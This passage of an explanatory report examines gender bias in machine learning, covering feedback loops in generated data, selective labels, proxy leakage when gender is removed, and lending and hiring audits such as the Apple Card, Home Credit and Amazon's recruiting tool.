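Repeated copying can also reduce a skew. In the earlier formula, the log odds of "she" in the output equal a + b × the log odds in the text. If b is between 0 and 1, the loop settles at log odds of a/(1 − b). With a = ln 2 and b = 0.5, a job that starts at 10% "she" goes to 40%, 62% and 72% in the first three rounds, and eventually to 80%. Every other job also ends at 80%, so the loop erases the differences between jobs but leaves a general lean towards women.

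In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 model write new instructions based on its previous ones for three generations. On a measure based on embeddings, the bias score of the least biased starting set rose from 0.08 to 0.11 and that of the most biased fell from 0.27 to 0.20, leaving the two still far apart. On a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, the score of the least biased set rose from 0.20 to 0.34 and that of the most biased hardly changed. The researchers never retrained the model on its output, so they tested only part of the loop.

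Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) studied image data in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They replaced 20% to 100% of the training images in two datasets with images that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. As the share of generated images rose, the gender gap in how well an image-matching model found the right picture narrowed steadily on one test set and showed no clear trend on another. Gender bias in two captioning models moved up and down without a trend.

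Chen and colleagues suggest that the original pictures were already as skewed as the generated ones, or that blurry generated faces hid people's gender. The captions may have reduced the skew too, because full captions produce less skewed pictures than the short prompts discussed earlier. The experiment also covered only one round of replacement.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 80%, and the true rate is 85% for both women and men. If its model predicts 95% for men, the lender gives them loans, sees 85% repay and can correct the estimate. If the model predicts 75% for women, the lender rejects them all and collects no evidence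 that the estimate was wrong. The next model's training data contains no false labels, but it lacks the repayment records that would correct the error.

Repayment outcomes can be missing for most loan requests. In the records from the lending site Prosper used in *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020), only 20,668 of 247,443 requests (8%) received funding. Funded borrowers had debts averaging 32% of their income, compared with 50% for all applicants, so a model trained on repayments learns from a financially stronger group. Lenders sometimes estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference, but the estimates can be wrong if rejected applicants differ in ways the records do not show. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in hiring and medical testing.

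Observed repayments can reduce a gender gap. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) examines a loan platform where human evaluators approved women more often than men. It attributes the smaller gap among repeat applicants to evaluators learning from past repayments, though repeat applicants may also differ from people who apply once. A person the platform never approves has no repayment history for evaluators to learn from.

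Advertising systems can limit the data even earlier, by deciding who sees a job advert. For *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), researchers ran gender-neutral adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart. The jobs have similar requirements, but the companies' existing drivers have different gender mixes. Facebook showed the two adverts to significantly different mixes of women and men, while LinkedIn did not. People who never see an advert cannot click on it, so a system that learns from clicks gets no record of their interest. The audit measured who saw the adverts, not what the systems learned afterwards.

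### What skewed pictures do to people's judgement

For *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the local language of 37 countries, and later of 52. The results showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50.

They then showed 130 Americans image search results for unfamiliar trades, such as peruker (wig-maker). Beforehand, participants tended to assume these workers were men. After pictures with equal numbers of women and men, 58% of answers named a woman as more likely to do the job, compared with 31% after pictures that were 90% men. Participants who saw the balanced pictures also chose a woman more often when hiring one of two candidates. The difference came mainly from the balanced pictures weakening the original assumption, since the mostly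 male pictures did not significantly change it. In a second experiment, mostly male pictures did strengthen the assumption, and pictures that were 70% women reversed it.

Effects for familiar jobs seem smaller. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 experiment by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, people who searched for pictures of occupations reported slightly stronger gender associations than people who searched for text. The text group's associations matched those of a control group.

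AI-generated pictures can have a similar effect. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, one woman and one man from each of three racial groups. They then showed participants Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Participants picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. The share of choices that went to men of any race rose by less, from 53.7% to 58.4%, so part of the change concerned race. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

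Glickman and Sharot also tested the full loop, in which a model is trained on people's judgments and its answers are then shown to other people, but they used facial expressions instead of gender. People judged 53% of sets of faces to be more sad than happy, when the true figure was 50%. A model trained on their answers classified 65% as more sad. New participants who saw the model's answers went from judging 50% of sets as more sad to 61% by the end of the session, while those who saw other people's answers showed no significant change. The experiments did not test how long such effects last.

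## Why a model without a gender variable can still be biased

A developer who is worried about gender bias can delete the gender column before training. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and the result is a gender-blind model, whose predictions depend only on the other features. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of an employer who removes gender from résumés. The argument for doing this has two premises:

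1. A model cannot use information that it does not receive.
2. Information that a model does not use cannot make it treat women and men unequally.

When critics accused Goldman Sachs of giving women lower credit limits than men on its Apple Card, the bank replied that gender was not an input to its scoring model, according to Kessler and Menajovsky of the Center for Financial Inclusion.

Deleting the gender column does not remove information about gender if other features carry it. Even a model that lacks this information can make errors that fall mainly on one gender.

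### How weak proxies combine

Some proxies, such as a first name, reveal a person's gender almost by themselves, but most are much weaker. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A visit to one website is weak evidence of gender, but a model can combine the evidence from the many websites in a browsing history.

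Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men visit each of 25 websites, and that among people of the same gender, visits to one site are unrelated to visits to another. If there are equal numbers of women and men, each visit multiplies the odds that a person is a woman by 60/40, or 1.5, and each site the person doesn't visit divides them by 1.5. Someone who visits 15 of the sites and skips 10 has odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. Guessing "woman" for anyone who visits more than half the sites gives these results:

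| Number of websites | 1 | 5 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

Real clues overlap, so accuracy usually rises more slowly than this. Still, a large set of features often contains enough clues to replace the missing column. Barocas and Selbst call this redundant encoding, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). They point out that the criteria most relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies, so removing the proxies can also remove useful information.

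In the Adult dataset, the census records used earlier to predict high income, Ceccon and colleagues could predict gender from the other features with an AUC of 0.93. When *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed the gender column, the models' accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the ratio between the shares of women and men they predicted to have high incomes.

Even a single weak proxy can absorb part of a gender penalty. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) explains this with a formula for a model that predicts salary from education:

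fitted weight of education = true weight + gender effect × covariance of gender and education / variance of education

Suppose each year of education adds $2,000 to a salary, and employers pay women $5,000 less than men with the same education. Half the workers are women. Men average 14 years of education and women 12, with a standard deviation of 2 years in each group. The formula gives education a weight of $2,500 a year instead of $2,000, because the model without a gender variable attributes part of the women's penalty to their shorter education. It predicts an average gap of $5,000 between men and women, of which education accounts for $4,000. The other $1,000 is a fifth of the original penalty, and the model also applies part of that penalty to men with little education.

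### The leakage test

An auditor can measure how much a set of features reveals about gender by training a second model to predict gender from them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the further the model's AUC is above that, the more the features reveal.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed an early version of this test. They measured the second model's balanced error rate, which is the average of its error rates for women and for men. They then connected this to the 80% rule, a US guideline under which women's selection rate should be at least 80% of men's. If a decision rule selects a share β of the women, the features allow it to break the guideline only when someone could predict gender from them with a balanced error rate of at most:

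1/2 − β/8

If β is 40%, the limit is 45%, so even a predictor that is wrong almost half the time is enough. But the theorem is about what someone could do with the features. The harmful rule in the proof selects the people whom the second model classifies as men, and a model trained to predict loan repayment might not do that.

A good result may only mean that the second model is weak and missed clues that a better one would find. Even when the overall score is low, the gender of a few people can be obvious. Suppose one field marks graduates of women's colleges, who make up 3% of the women and none of the men. The AUC for that field is only 0.515, but the field identifies every one of those graduates as a woman.

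Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes searching each feature for values at which one group is concentrated. The threshold depends on how common the group is overall. If women are half the records, being in a range where 95% of people are women multiplies the odds that someone is a woman by 19. If women are only 20% of the records, the same increase in odds corresponds to a range that is 83% women. A fixed cut-off of 95% would therefore require much stronger evidence to flag a proxy for the less common gender.

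### Leakage in Taiwanese credit data

*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, January 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret leakage. The researchers used 30,000 records from Taiwan to predict which credit card customers would default. They tested twelve set-ups, combining two kinds of model with three ways of handling the shortage of defaults, with and without features such as age and marital status.

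The standard fairness measures were close to ideal. In the best case, the lower selection rate was 99% of the higher one. The differences between women and men in selection and error rates were often near zero. But the researchers could predict gender from the remaining features, with an AUC of up to 0.65. The AUC was higher when the features included age and marital status.

This shows only that the features contain some information about gender, although Navya and colleagues treat it as proof of hidden bias. It does not show that the credit models used that information, or that any customer got a wrong score as a result. The study also found that age contributed more to the predictions for women than to those for men. That can happen even when a model applies one formula to everyone, if the women and men in the data differ in age.

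Removing the leakage could make the results less fair. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on several datasets, including the Taiwanese one. Some of the experiments used data altered to widen the difference in outcome rates between groups. In the Taiwanese results, one method reduced the leakage score of the model's internal features from 0.63 to 0.52, close to what guessing would give. But the gap in error rates grew from 0.08 to 0.14, and the AUC for predicting default fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

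There is a mathematical reason for this. If a model's internal features reveal nothing about gender, it has to select women and men at equal rates. When their true rates differ, some of its predictions must then be wrong:

men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ difference between their true rates

If 12% of men and 8% of women default, the two error rates must add up to at least 4 percentage points.

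The near-ideal fairness scores don't prove that the Taiwanese models were harmless. Navya and colleagues compared the predictions with recorded defaults, so the scores could not reveal errors in those records. They did not report whether the predicted risks were calibrated for each gender. A model can overstate the risk of every woman and still have identical selection and error rates for women and men.

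### Averaging women's and men's rates

That can happen when gender affects the outcome and the other features don't fully reveal it. For people with the same recorded features, the best a gender-blind model can do is to predict their average:

blind estimate = men's share × men's rate + women's share × women's rate

The shares are calculated among people with these features. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) derives a general version of this formula from the rules of probability.

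Suppose that, among loan applicants with a certain income and credit history, men default at 12% and women at 8%. If 80% of these applicants are men, a model without a gender variable estimates each applicant's risk at 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 8% = 11.2%. This overstates the women's risk by 3.2 percentage points and understates the men's by 0.8.

Among 1,000 such applicants, the model predicts 112 defaults. That total is correct, since 96 men and 16 women default. But a lender that rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 10% would turn down all 200 women, although their actual risk is below that limit. It would also turn down all the men, so its selection and error rates would be the same for both genders.

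The size of the errors depends on the mix of applicants:

| Men's share of applicants with these features | Estimate for everyone | Women's risk overstated by | Men's risk understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11.8% | 3.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 80% | 11.2% | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 10.0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 8.8% | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |

The gender with fewer people in the training data always gets the larger error. The errors disadvantage whichever gender has the lower risk, which in this example is women.

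*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found that a gender-blind lending model was calibrated for men but slightly overstated women's risk of default. Models that leave out race can make similar errors. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey records of 18,000 US adults to estimate diabetes risk, and assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Their race-blind model gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimated risk had diabetes. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a worthwhile screening, and about 9% of white patients would have had one they didn't need.

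Averaging does no harm if women and men with the same features have the same risk. The two rates in the formula are then equal, so the shares don't affect the average. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with an invented insurance portfolio in which a protected characteristic has a correlation of 0.9 with one feature, but expected claims depend only on a different feature. A leakage test would give a strong warning, but adding the protected characteristic to the model would not change any price.

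Proxies also reduce averaging errors. If the features revealed every applicant's gender, the shares in the formula would all be 0% or 100%, and the blind model would correctly give women 8% and men 12%. Whether a model should reconstruct gender this way depends on whether the recorded rates are accurate.

### Four combinations of labels and proxies

The effect of deleting gender therefore depends on both the labels and the proxies. The table below covers the extreme cases, in which the other features reveal an applicant's gender either completely or not at all. Half the applicants are women. With trustworthy labels, the true and recorded default rates are 8% for women and 12% for men. With biased labels, the true rate is 10% for both, but the lender's staff record some women's late payments as defaults, so the recorded rates are 14% for women and 10% for men.

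| | Strong proxies | Weak proxies |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy labels** | Women 8%, men 12%. Deletion changes nothing, and both estimates are right. | Everyone 10%. Deletion does harm, because it overstates women's risk by 2 points and understates men's by 2. |
| **Biased labels** | Women 14%, men 10%. Deletion changes nothing, and the model still overstates women's risk by 4 points. | Everyone 12%. Deletion helps, because the false gap disappears and the overstatement for women falls from 4 points to 2. |

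Even where deletion helps, it spreads the error across both groups. The model used to overstate women's risk by 4 points and men's by 0, and now it overstates both by 2. The average squared error falls by half, from (4² + 0²)/2 = 8 to (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. A lender that approves the safest applicants would no longer rank women behind equally reliable men.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature is linked to the true outcome in one direction and to the recorded outcome in the other. For gender, this would apply if women defaulted less often than comparable men but the records showed them defaulting more. (The proof assumes that the estimate changes in a straight line with the feature, which is always true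 of a feature with two values.) However, developers usually have only the recorded outcome, so they have to assume the direction of the true link.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested both kinds of proxy with biased labels. Staff had scored 1,112 applications to a master's programme from 4 to 20, and the researchers raised the men's scores and lowered the women's. They then trained models on the altered scores without a gender column. One model used embeddings of the application documents, from which the researchers could predict gender with an AUC of 0.996.

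To measure the bias, they ran a gender-swap test, changing the names, pronouns and other cues in each application. They also derived a formula for the gap between the male and female versions:

gap in predicted scores = gap with unaltered labels + gap added to the labels × change in the predicted probability of being a man

Rewriting the applications changed that probability by 0.91. If the researchers added 1 point to men's scores and took 1 from women's, the model would reproduce 1.82 points (2 × 0.91) of the 2-point difference. When they changed scores by 2.5 points in each direction, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

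Hiding names, pronouns and similar cues before creating the embeddings lowered the AUC for gender only to 0.813. Isley and colleagues got a better result by replacing the embeddings with 396 specific measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience. The AUC for gender fell to 0.617, and the model showed almost no bias in the gender-swap test, no matter how much they had altered the scores. That AUC is close to the 0.65 in the Taiwanese study, which is another reason not to treat such a figure as proof of harm.

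The improvement may come as much from choosing relevant measures as from the weaker proxies. It also depends on how the labels are biased. When Isley and colleagues instead altered the scores to reward degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men had taken, the quality of the selected applicants fell as the reward grew. The 396 measures included the applicant's degree subject, so the model could learn the unfair preference directly.

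In Isley and colleagues' tests with unaltered scores, the model based on embeddings scored the female versions of applications 0.64 points higher, with a margin of 0.56, while a model with fuller information showed virtually no bias. The first model had apparently used gender cues in place of relevant facts that the embeddings missed. Isley and colleagues suggest that Amazon's tool could have marked down the word "women's" for a similar reason, and not only because past hiring decisions were biased.

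Ceccon and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels are also consistent with the table. Wrong labels did the most damage in datasets whose features strongly revealed group membership, including the census records and the chest X-rays, where the AUC for gender was above 0.99. In two datasets where the AUC for race was below 0.7, the gap in true positive rates did not change significantly, even when every positive label for the disadvantaged group was wrong. In one of the two, the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell, as expected if the model spread the error across both groups. When the researchers removed the features most closely linked to gender from the census records, one at a time, wrong labels did less damage.

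A leakage test can show roughly which column of the table a model belongs in, and a label audit can show which row. Both require gender data, even if the developer leaves gender out of the model.

### Reasons for leaving gender out

A gender-blind model gives two people with the same recorded features the same score. In the loan example, a gender-aware model would estimate a 12% default risk for a man and 8% for a woman with an identical application. The man could object that he is paying for other men's defaults, and the estimates being more accurate on average does not resolve his objection. Many laws similarly distinguish between using a protected characteristic directly and using features that correlate with it. Equal scores for equal features offer less protection when proxies are strong, because few women and men then have the same recorded features.

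Some people also object to the implications of a gender-aware model. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe the drawbacks of leaving race out of medical predictions, but they accept that there may be good reasons to do so, such as guarding against the belief that biology determines the differences between races. A developer could have a similar worry about a model that treats being a woman as a risk factor in itself.

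Privacy is a separate reason not to collect gender data. An organisation cannot leak or misuse data it never collected, and Kessler and Menajovsky consider privacy a legitimate concern where governments or companies have used such data against minorities. But discrimination is harder to detect without the data, so they ask whether a third party could hold it securely. Auditors could then compare results for women and men without giving gender to the lender's model.

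Leaving gender out of a model also gives some protection against deliberate misuse, because a lender that wants to reject women cannot penalise the gender variable directly. But the lender can still discriminate through its choice of other features. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a bank that discriminates against Black applicants by basing its risk estimates only on their postcodes and ignoring the other information it has. A lender could do the same to women by penalising part-time work and ignoring the records of part-time workers who had always paid on time.

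## Lending: what happened when gender was left out

In November 2019, three months after Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, the tech entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and customer service could not explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had also received a much better offer than his wife, though they shared their accounts and assets. Goldman Sachs, which made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days but denied having considered gender. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* quotes the bank as saying "we do not know your gender or marital status."

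The New York State Department of Financial Services examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The department did fault the bank's customer service and its failure to explain its decisions to customers.

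This was a weak test of a gender-blind model. As *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* points out, comparing people with the same recorded features will almost always find no gap, even if the model misjudges one group's risk. To detect that misjudgment, an auditor has to check whether women repay better than men with the same score, but the regulator's report gives no repayment figures. Its data ended when the complaints began, too soon after the launch for many borrowers to have defaulted.

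The mortgage example may also be a case of uneven measurement. If both spouses pay the mortgage but only the husband's name is on it, only his credit record improves. The regulator warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

### Three sets of rules for the same borrowers

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, had data that covered both gender and repayment. It came from Home Credit, an international online lender, and described more than 300,000 borrowers. They trained models on it under three sets of rules:

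| May the lender collect gender? | May the model use it to decide on a loan? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Singapore |
| Yes | No | European Union |
| No | No | United States |

Kelley and colleagues found that banning the use of gender in lending decisions increased discrimination against women and reduced profit. Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge that discrimination rose nearly 2.8 times, and that profit fell by about 0.25% because the lender made fewer loans. According to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, letting the model use gender in one simulation cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. With a cut of that size, a lender that had been rejecting 20 of every 100 women would reject 10 to 14.

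Ovchinnikov attributes this to the averaging error described in the previous section. In his example, a woman with three years of work experience is as safe a borrower as a man with five, and both are just safe enough to get a loan. If 80% of past borrowers are men, which he gives as the global average, a gender-blind model rejects everyone with three years' experience.

Kelley and colleagues think machine-learning models also go wrong when their features are chosen without data on gender. Developers usually let a program choose which features to keep, and without that data it may discard features that are useful only in combination with gender. Even so, the machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression, the traditional method, and were more accurate and more profitable. Stancu (2025) found a similar pattern in Romanian mortgage data, where a random forest was the most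 accurate and least discriminatory model, though other machine-learning methods varied in fairness.

### What the 2.8 measures

The figure of 2.8 is based on positive predictive value, which for a lender is the share of approved applicants who repay. If 95% of approved women repay but only 90% of approved men repay, the lender may have turned away women who were as safe as some of the men it accepted. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024), FinDev Gateway's guide for lenders, likewise infers from women's better repayment that lenders have held them to a higher standard.

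*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* warns against inferring that a lender was harder on women because they repay more often than men. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk correctly and approves anyone with a risk below 10%. Half the women have a risk of 2% and half 8%, while half the men have a risk of 6% and half 9%. The lender approves everybody, so it can't have been harder on women, yet 95% of the women repay, compared with 92.5% of the men. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A group's average repayment rate reveals little about the borrowers near the cut-off, where a lender's bias would have its effect.

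The objection weakens Kelley and colleagues' comparison less than it would weaken a single gap between women and men, because they kept the data the same and changed only the rules. Removing gender must have changed whom the model approved. But a multiple doesn't show the size of the gap, which could have grown from 0.5 points to 1.4 or from 5 points to 14. The change in women's rejection rate is easier to interpret, and the higher profit suggests that most of the extra women would have repaid.

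### Substitutes for the gender column

Kelley and colleagues also tested what a lender could do if its final model can't use gender. The lender can rebalance the training data by removing some men's records or duplicating women's. In Ovchinnikov's example, women then make up a larger share of the applicants with three years' experience, and the model approves everyone with that much experience. More women get loans, but so do some men who are too risky, which reduces profit.

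Another method uses gender only to tune the model. Developers decide how many features to keep while gender is in the data, then fit the weights without it. This also reduced discrimination and lowered profit slightly.

The most effective substitute for gender data was predicted gender. A lender that works in several countries can train a second model in those where it may collect gender data, then use it to predict applicants' gender in the others. The predictions were up to 91% accurate. Using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. If both figures are relative to the gender-blind model, the lender would recover more than half the lost profit, and discrimination would fall to about its level with real gender data (0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84 times that level).

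If 80% of applicants are men, an accuracy of 91% is only 11 percentage points better than guessing "man" every time. The result helps explain why deleting gender made a difference even though the other features contained so many clues to it. The gender-blind model learned to predict default, and it apparently made only partial use of those clues. The second model's mistakes can also harm individuals, because a low-risk woman whom it misclassifies as a man may lose a loan she would have got if the lender had known her gender.

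### An audit of 79,251 American loans

The December 2025 audit in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* examines a working lender's decisions rather than simulated ones. It covers three-year personal loans that a large US online platform issued in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement and without using gender. The auditors obtained every feature the platform's risk model used and each borrower's monthly repayments.

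Researchers compared the lender's returns on loans to women and men, a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker. Suppose a lender gives 100 people $100 each for a year at 20% interest. If 10 of them repay nothing, it gets back 90 × $120 = $10,800, a return of 8%. If only 9 people in a second group of 100 repay nothing, it gets back $10,920, a return of 9.2%. A lender that judged both groups' risks correctly would charge the second group a lower interest rate, and the returns would be about equal. Because the interest rate adjusts to the risk, this test largely avoids the problem of inframarginality.

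| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 31,383 | 34,375 |
| Average interest rate | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Lender's annual return | 9.1% | 8.3% |

Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest, so the lender earned more from them. Loans to women were also more profitable than loans to men within each racial group.

The auditors considered other explanations for the gap. Lenders may want higher returns from riskier borrowers, and this one did, but that should have made loans to men more profitable. The platform's target returns were also too similar to matter much. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, another version of the audit by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, reports average targets of about 6.7% to 6.8% for every group. Men might also have been better at turning down expensive offers. To test this, the auditors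 used a second set of 125,345 applications to estimate what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and the gap remained.

The remaining possible cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the auditors trained a gender-blind model on the same features. This model was calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk. At any given interest rate on the platform, women defaulted slightly less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model also overestimated women's risk.

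When the auditors gave their model gender and race, its estimates matched the actual default rates for both women and men. They calculated that if a lender used this model, women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points and men's would fall by 0.5 points. Men's average interest rate would rise by 0.3 points, while women's would stay about the same. The auditors added gender and race at the same time, so these figures do not isolate the effect of gender.

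The platform inferred gender from first names but could not do so for 17% of the loans, which had a default rate of 12.3%. Even if all of those loans had gone to women, women's overall default rate would have been about 11.0%, still below men's 11.8%. Random errors in the genders it did infer would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The profit test has a more serious limit, which is that it covers prices but not approvals. A lender that turned women away at random but charged the rest a fair price would pass it. The audit also covers only one lender, and it doesn't establish why women repaid better than their records predicted. The auditors suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in how much friends and family can help when money is short. They note that US law forbids lenders from using the gender-aware model, though Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports that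 the current administration is working to dismantle fair-lending regulation.

### Car loans at a European bank

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, studied 79,386 car loans that a European bank issued between 2003 and 2009. Women were 27% of the borrowers and were safer to lend to. Of the women, 1.3% missed two monthly payments in a row, compared with 1.8% of the men. With the other features held constant, a woman's odds of missing two in a row were 37% lower than a man's.

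The researchers built one model with gender and one without, and calculated whom each would reject. They counted only unmarried customers, because in many married couples the husband applies for both. If the lender rejected 60% of these customers, the results would be:

| | Women rejected | Men rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model without gender | 54% | 65% |
| Model with gender | 45% | 71% |

If gender were removed, 9 of every 100 unmarried women would be refused a loan they would otherwise get, and 6 of every 100 unmarried men would gain one. The rejection rates would still differ, because the other features favour women.

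Adding gender made little difference to the models' accuracy. On loans held back for testing, the AUC was 0.890 with or without gender. In the American audit, it was 0.667 with gender and race and 0.665 without. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, likewise found that splitting a Mexican lender's model by gender made its lending fairer with little effect on accuracy. Adding gender mostly reorders people whose scores were already close, which hardly changes the AUC but can decide whether those near the cut-off get a loan.

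Other features also take over part of gender's role. When Andreeva and Matuszyk removed gender, the model added more to the score for working in a mostly female occupation and subtracted less for being divorced or widowed, which was more common among the women. The occupation adjustment helps a man in a mostly female occupation but not a woman in a mostly male one. Also removing marital status, income and occupation, the three features most directly linked to gender, lowered the AUC from 0.890 to 0.881.

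Fitting the model to men's and women's records separately shows the effects for each gender that a gender-blind model averages together. The table gives the number by which each feature multiplied the odds of default, compared with borrowers who were married or had no children.

| | Gender-blind model | Men's records only | Women's records only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 4.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Divorced | 6.3 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
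| Widowed | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Three or more children | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The gender-blind model overstates how much being unmarried adds to a woman's risk of default. It understates how much having three or more children adds, so a gender-blind lender could be too generous to women with large families. The effect of having three or more children is statistically significant only in the women's records, so a program that chose features without seeing gender might discard that feature, as Kelley and colleagues' explanation predicts. The women's figures are less certain than the men's because they rest on only 220 defaults.

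The bank had already approved all these borrowers, and fewer than 2% of them defaulted. Rejecting 60% of them is a way to compare the models, and the effect on a real pool of applicants could be larger or smaller.

### Subprime credit scores

Many lenders rely on credit scores from outside companies, so an error in a score can affect every lender that uses it. *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending* (Bennett, 2025) describes a study by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang of subprime borrowers, who have weak credit. Women's scores were 6 to 8 points lower than men's after the researchers controlled for payment history, debts and length of credit history.

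That difference might reflect some other sign of risk, so it does not prove an error by itself. The stronger evidence is that women defaulted less often than men with the same score in some cases and equally often in the rest. Where the rates were equal, the score measured their risk correctly. The scores also predicted default slightly better among men for most types of loan. Liu argues that a difference of 6 to 8 points can mean higher interest, lower limits and more rejections over several rounds of borrowing.

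### When the hidden group is the riskier one

In all four studies, women repaid at least as well as men with the same features or score, and usually better. Leaving gender out hid that advantage. If women were the riskier group, leaving gender out would help them, because averaging them with men would lead the lender to understate their risk.

Women are not the riskier group overall in any of the four datasets, but the American audit found this reversal for race. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and the blind model underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Giving the model race and gender would lower Black borrowers' approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. A rule that lenders must ignore race and gender therefore disadvantaged women and helped Black borrowers at the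 same company.

Hiding gender can also help women when people make the decisions. In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women*, Jung (2025) showed 720 loan officers in Egypt past small-business loan applications with randomly assigned names. The officers approved the same application 6.2% more often when the name was male. The gap was largest for weak applications, such as those for loans that later defaulted, so the officers were being generous to men rather than harsh to women. If the names had been hidden, the officers could not have used them to favour men.

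Favouritism of this kind can distort the records that models learn from. Suppose officers approve men with a weak business plan but reject women with an equally weak one, and nobody records the quality of the plan. Among approved borrowers with the same recorded features, women will then repay better than men, even if the women and men who apply are equally safe. A gender-aware model trained on those loans would underestimate the risk of lending to women who apply. Andreeva and Matuszyk had no data on rejected applicants, so they could not rule this out. The American audit is less vulnerable to this problem because software made every decision using features that the auditors could see.

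## Hiring, biographies, insurance and sentencing: what happened when gender was left out

The effect of removing gender is harder to judge in hiring than in lending. Lenders eventually learn whether a borrower repaid, but hiring tools rarely have such a clear outcome to learn from.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. As Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, the team created 500 models for different jobs and locations. It taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. Dastin's Reuters report relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

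By 2015, Amazon had realised that its résumé-screening models were biased against women applying for technical jobs. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common skills, such as writing code, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

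Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms that had revealed the problem, but Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. For example, a model that ignores the word "women's" can still favor candidates who use "executed", a verb more common on male engineers' résumés.

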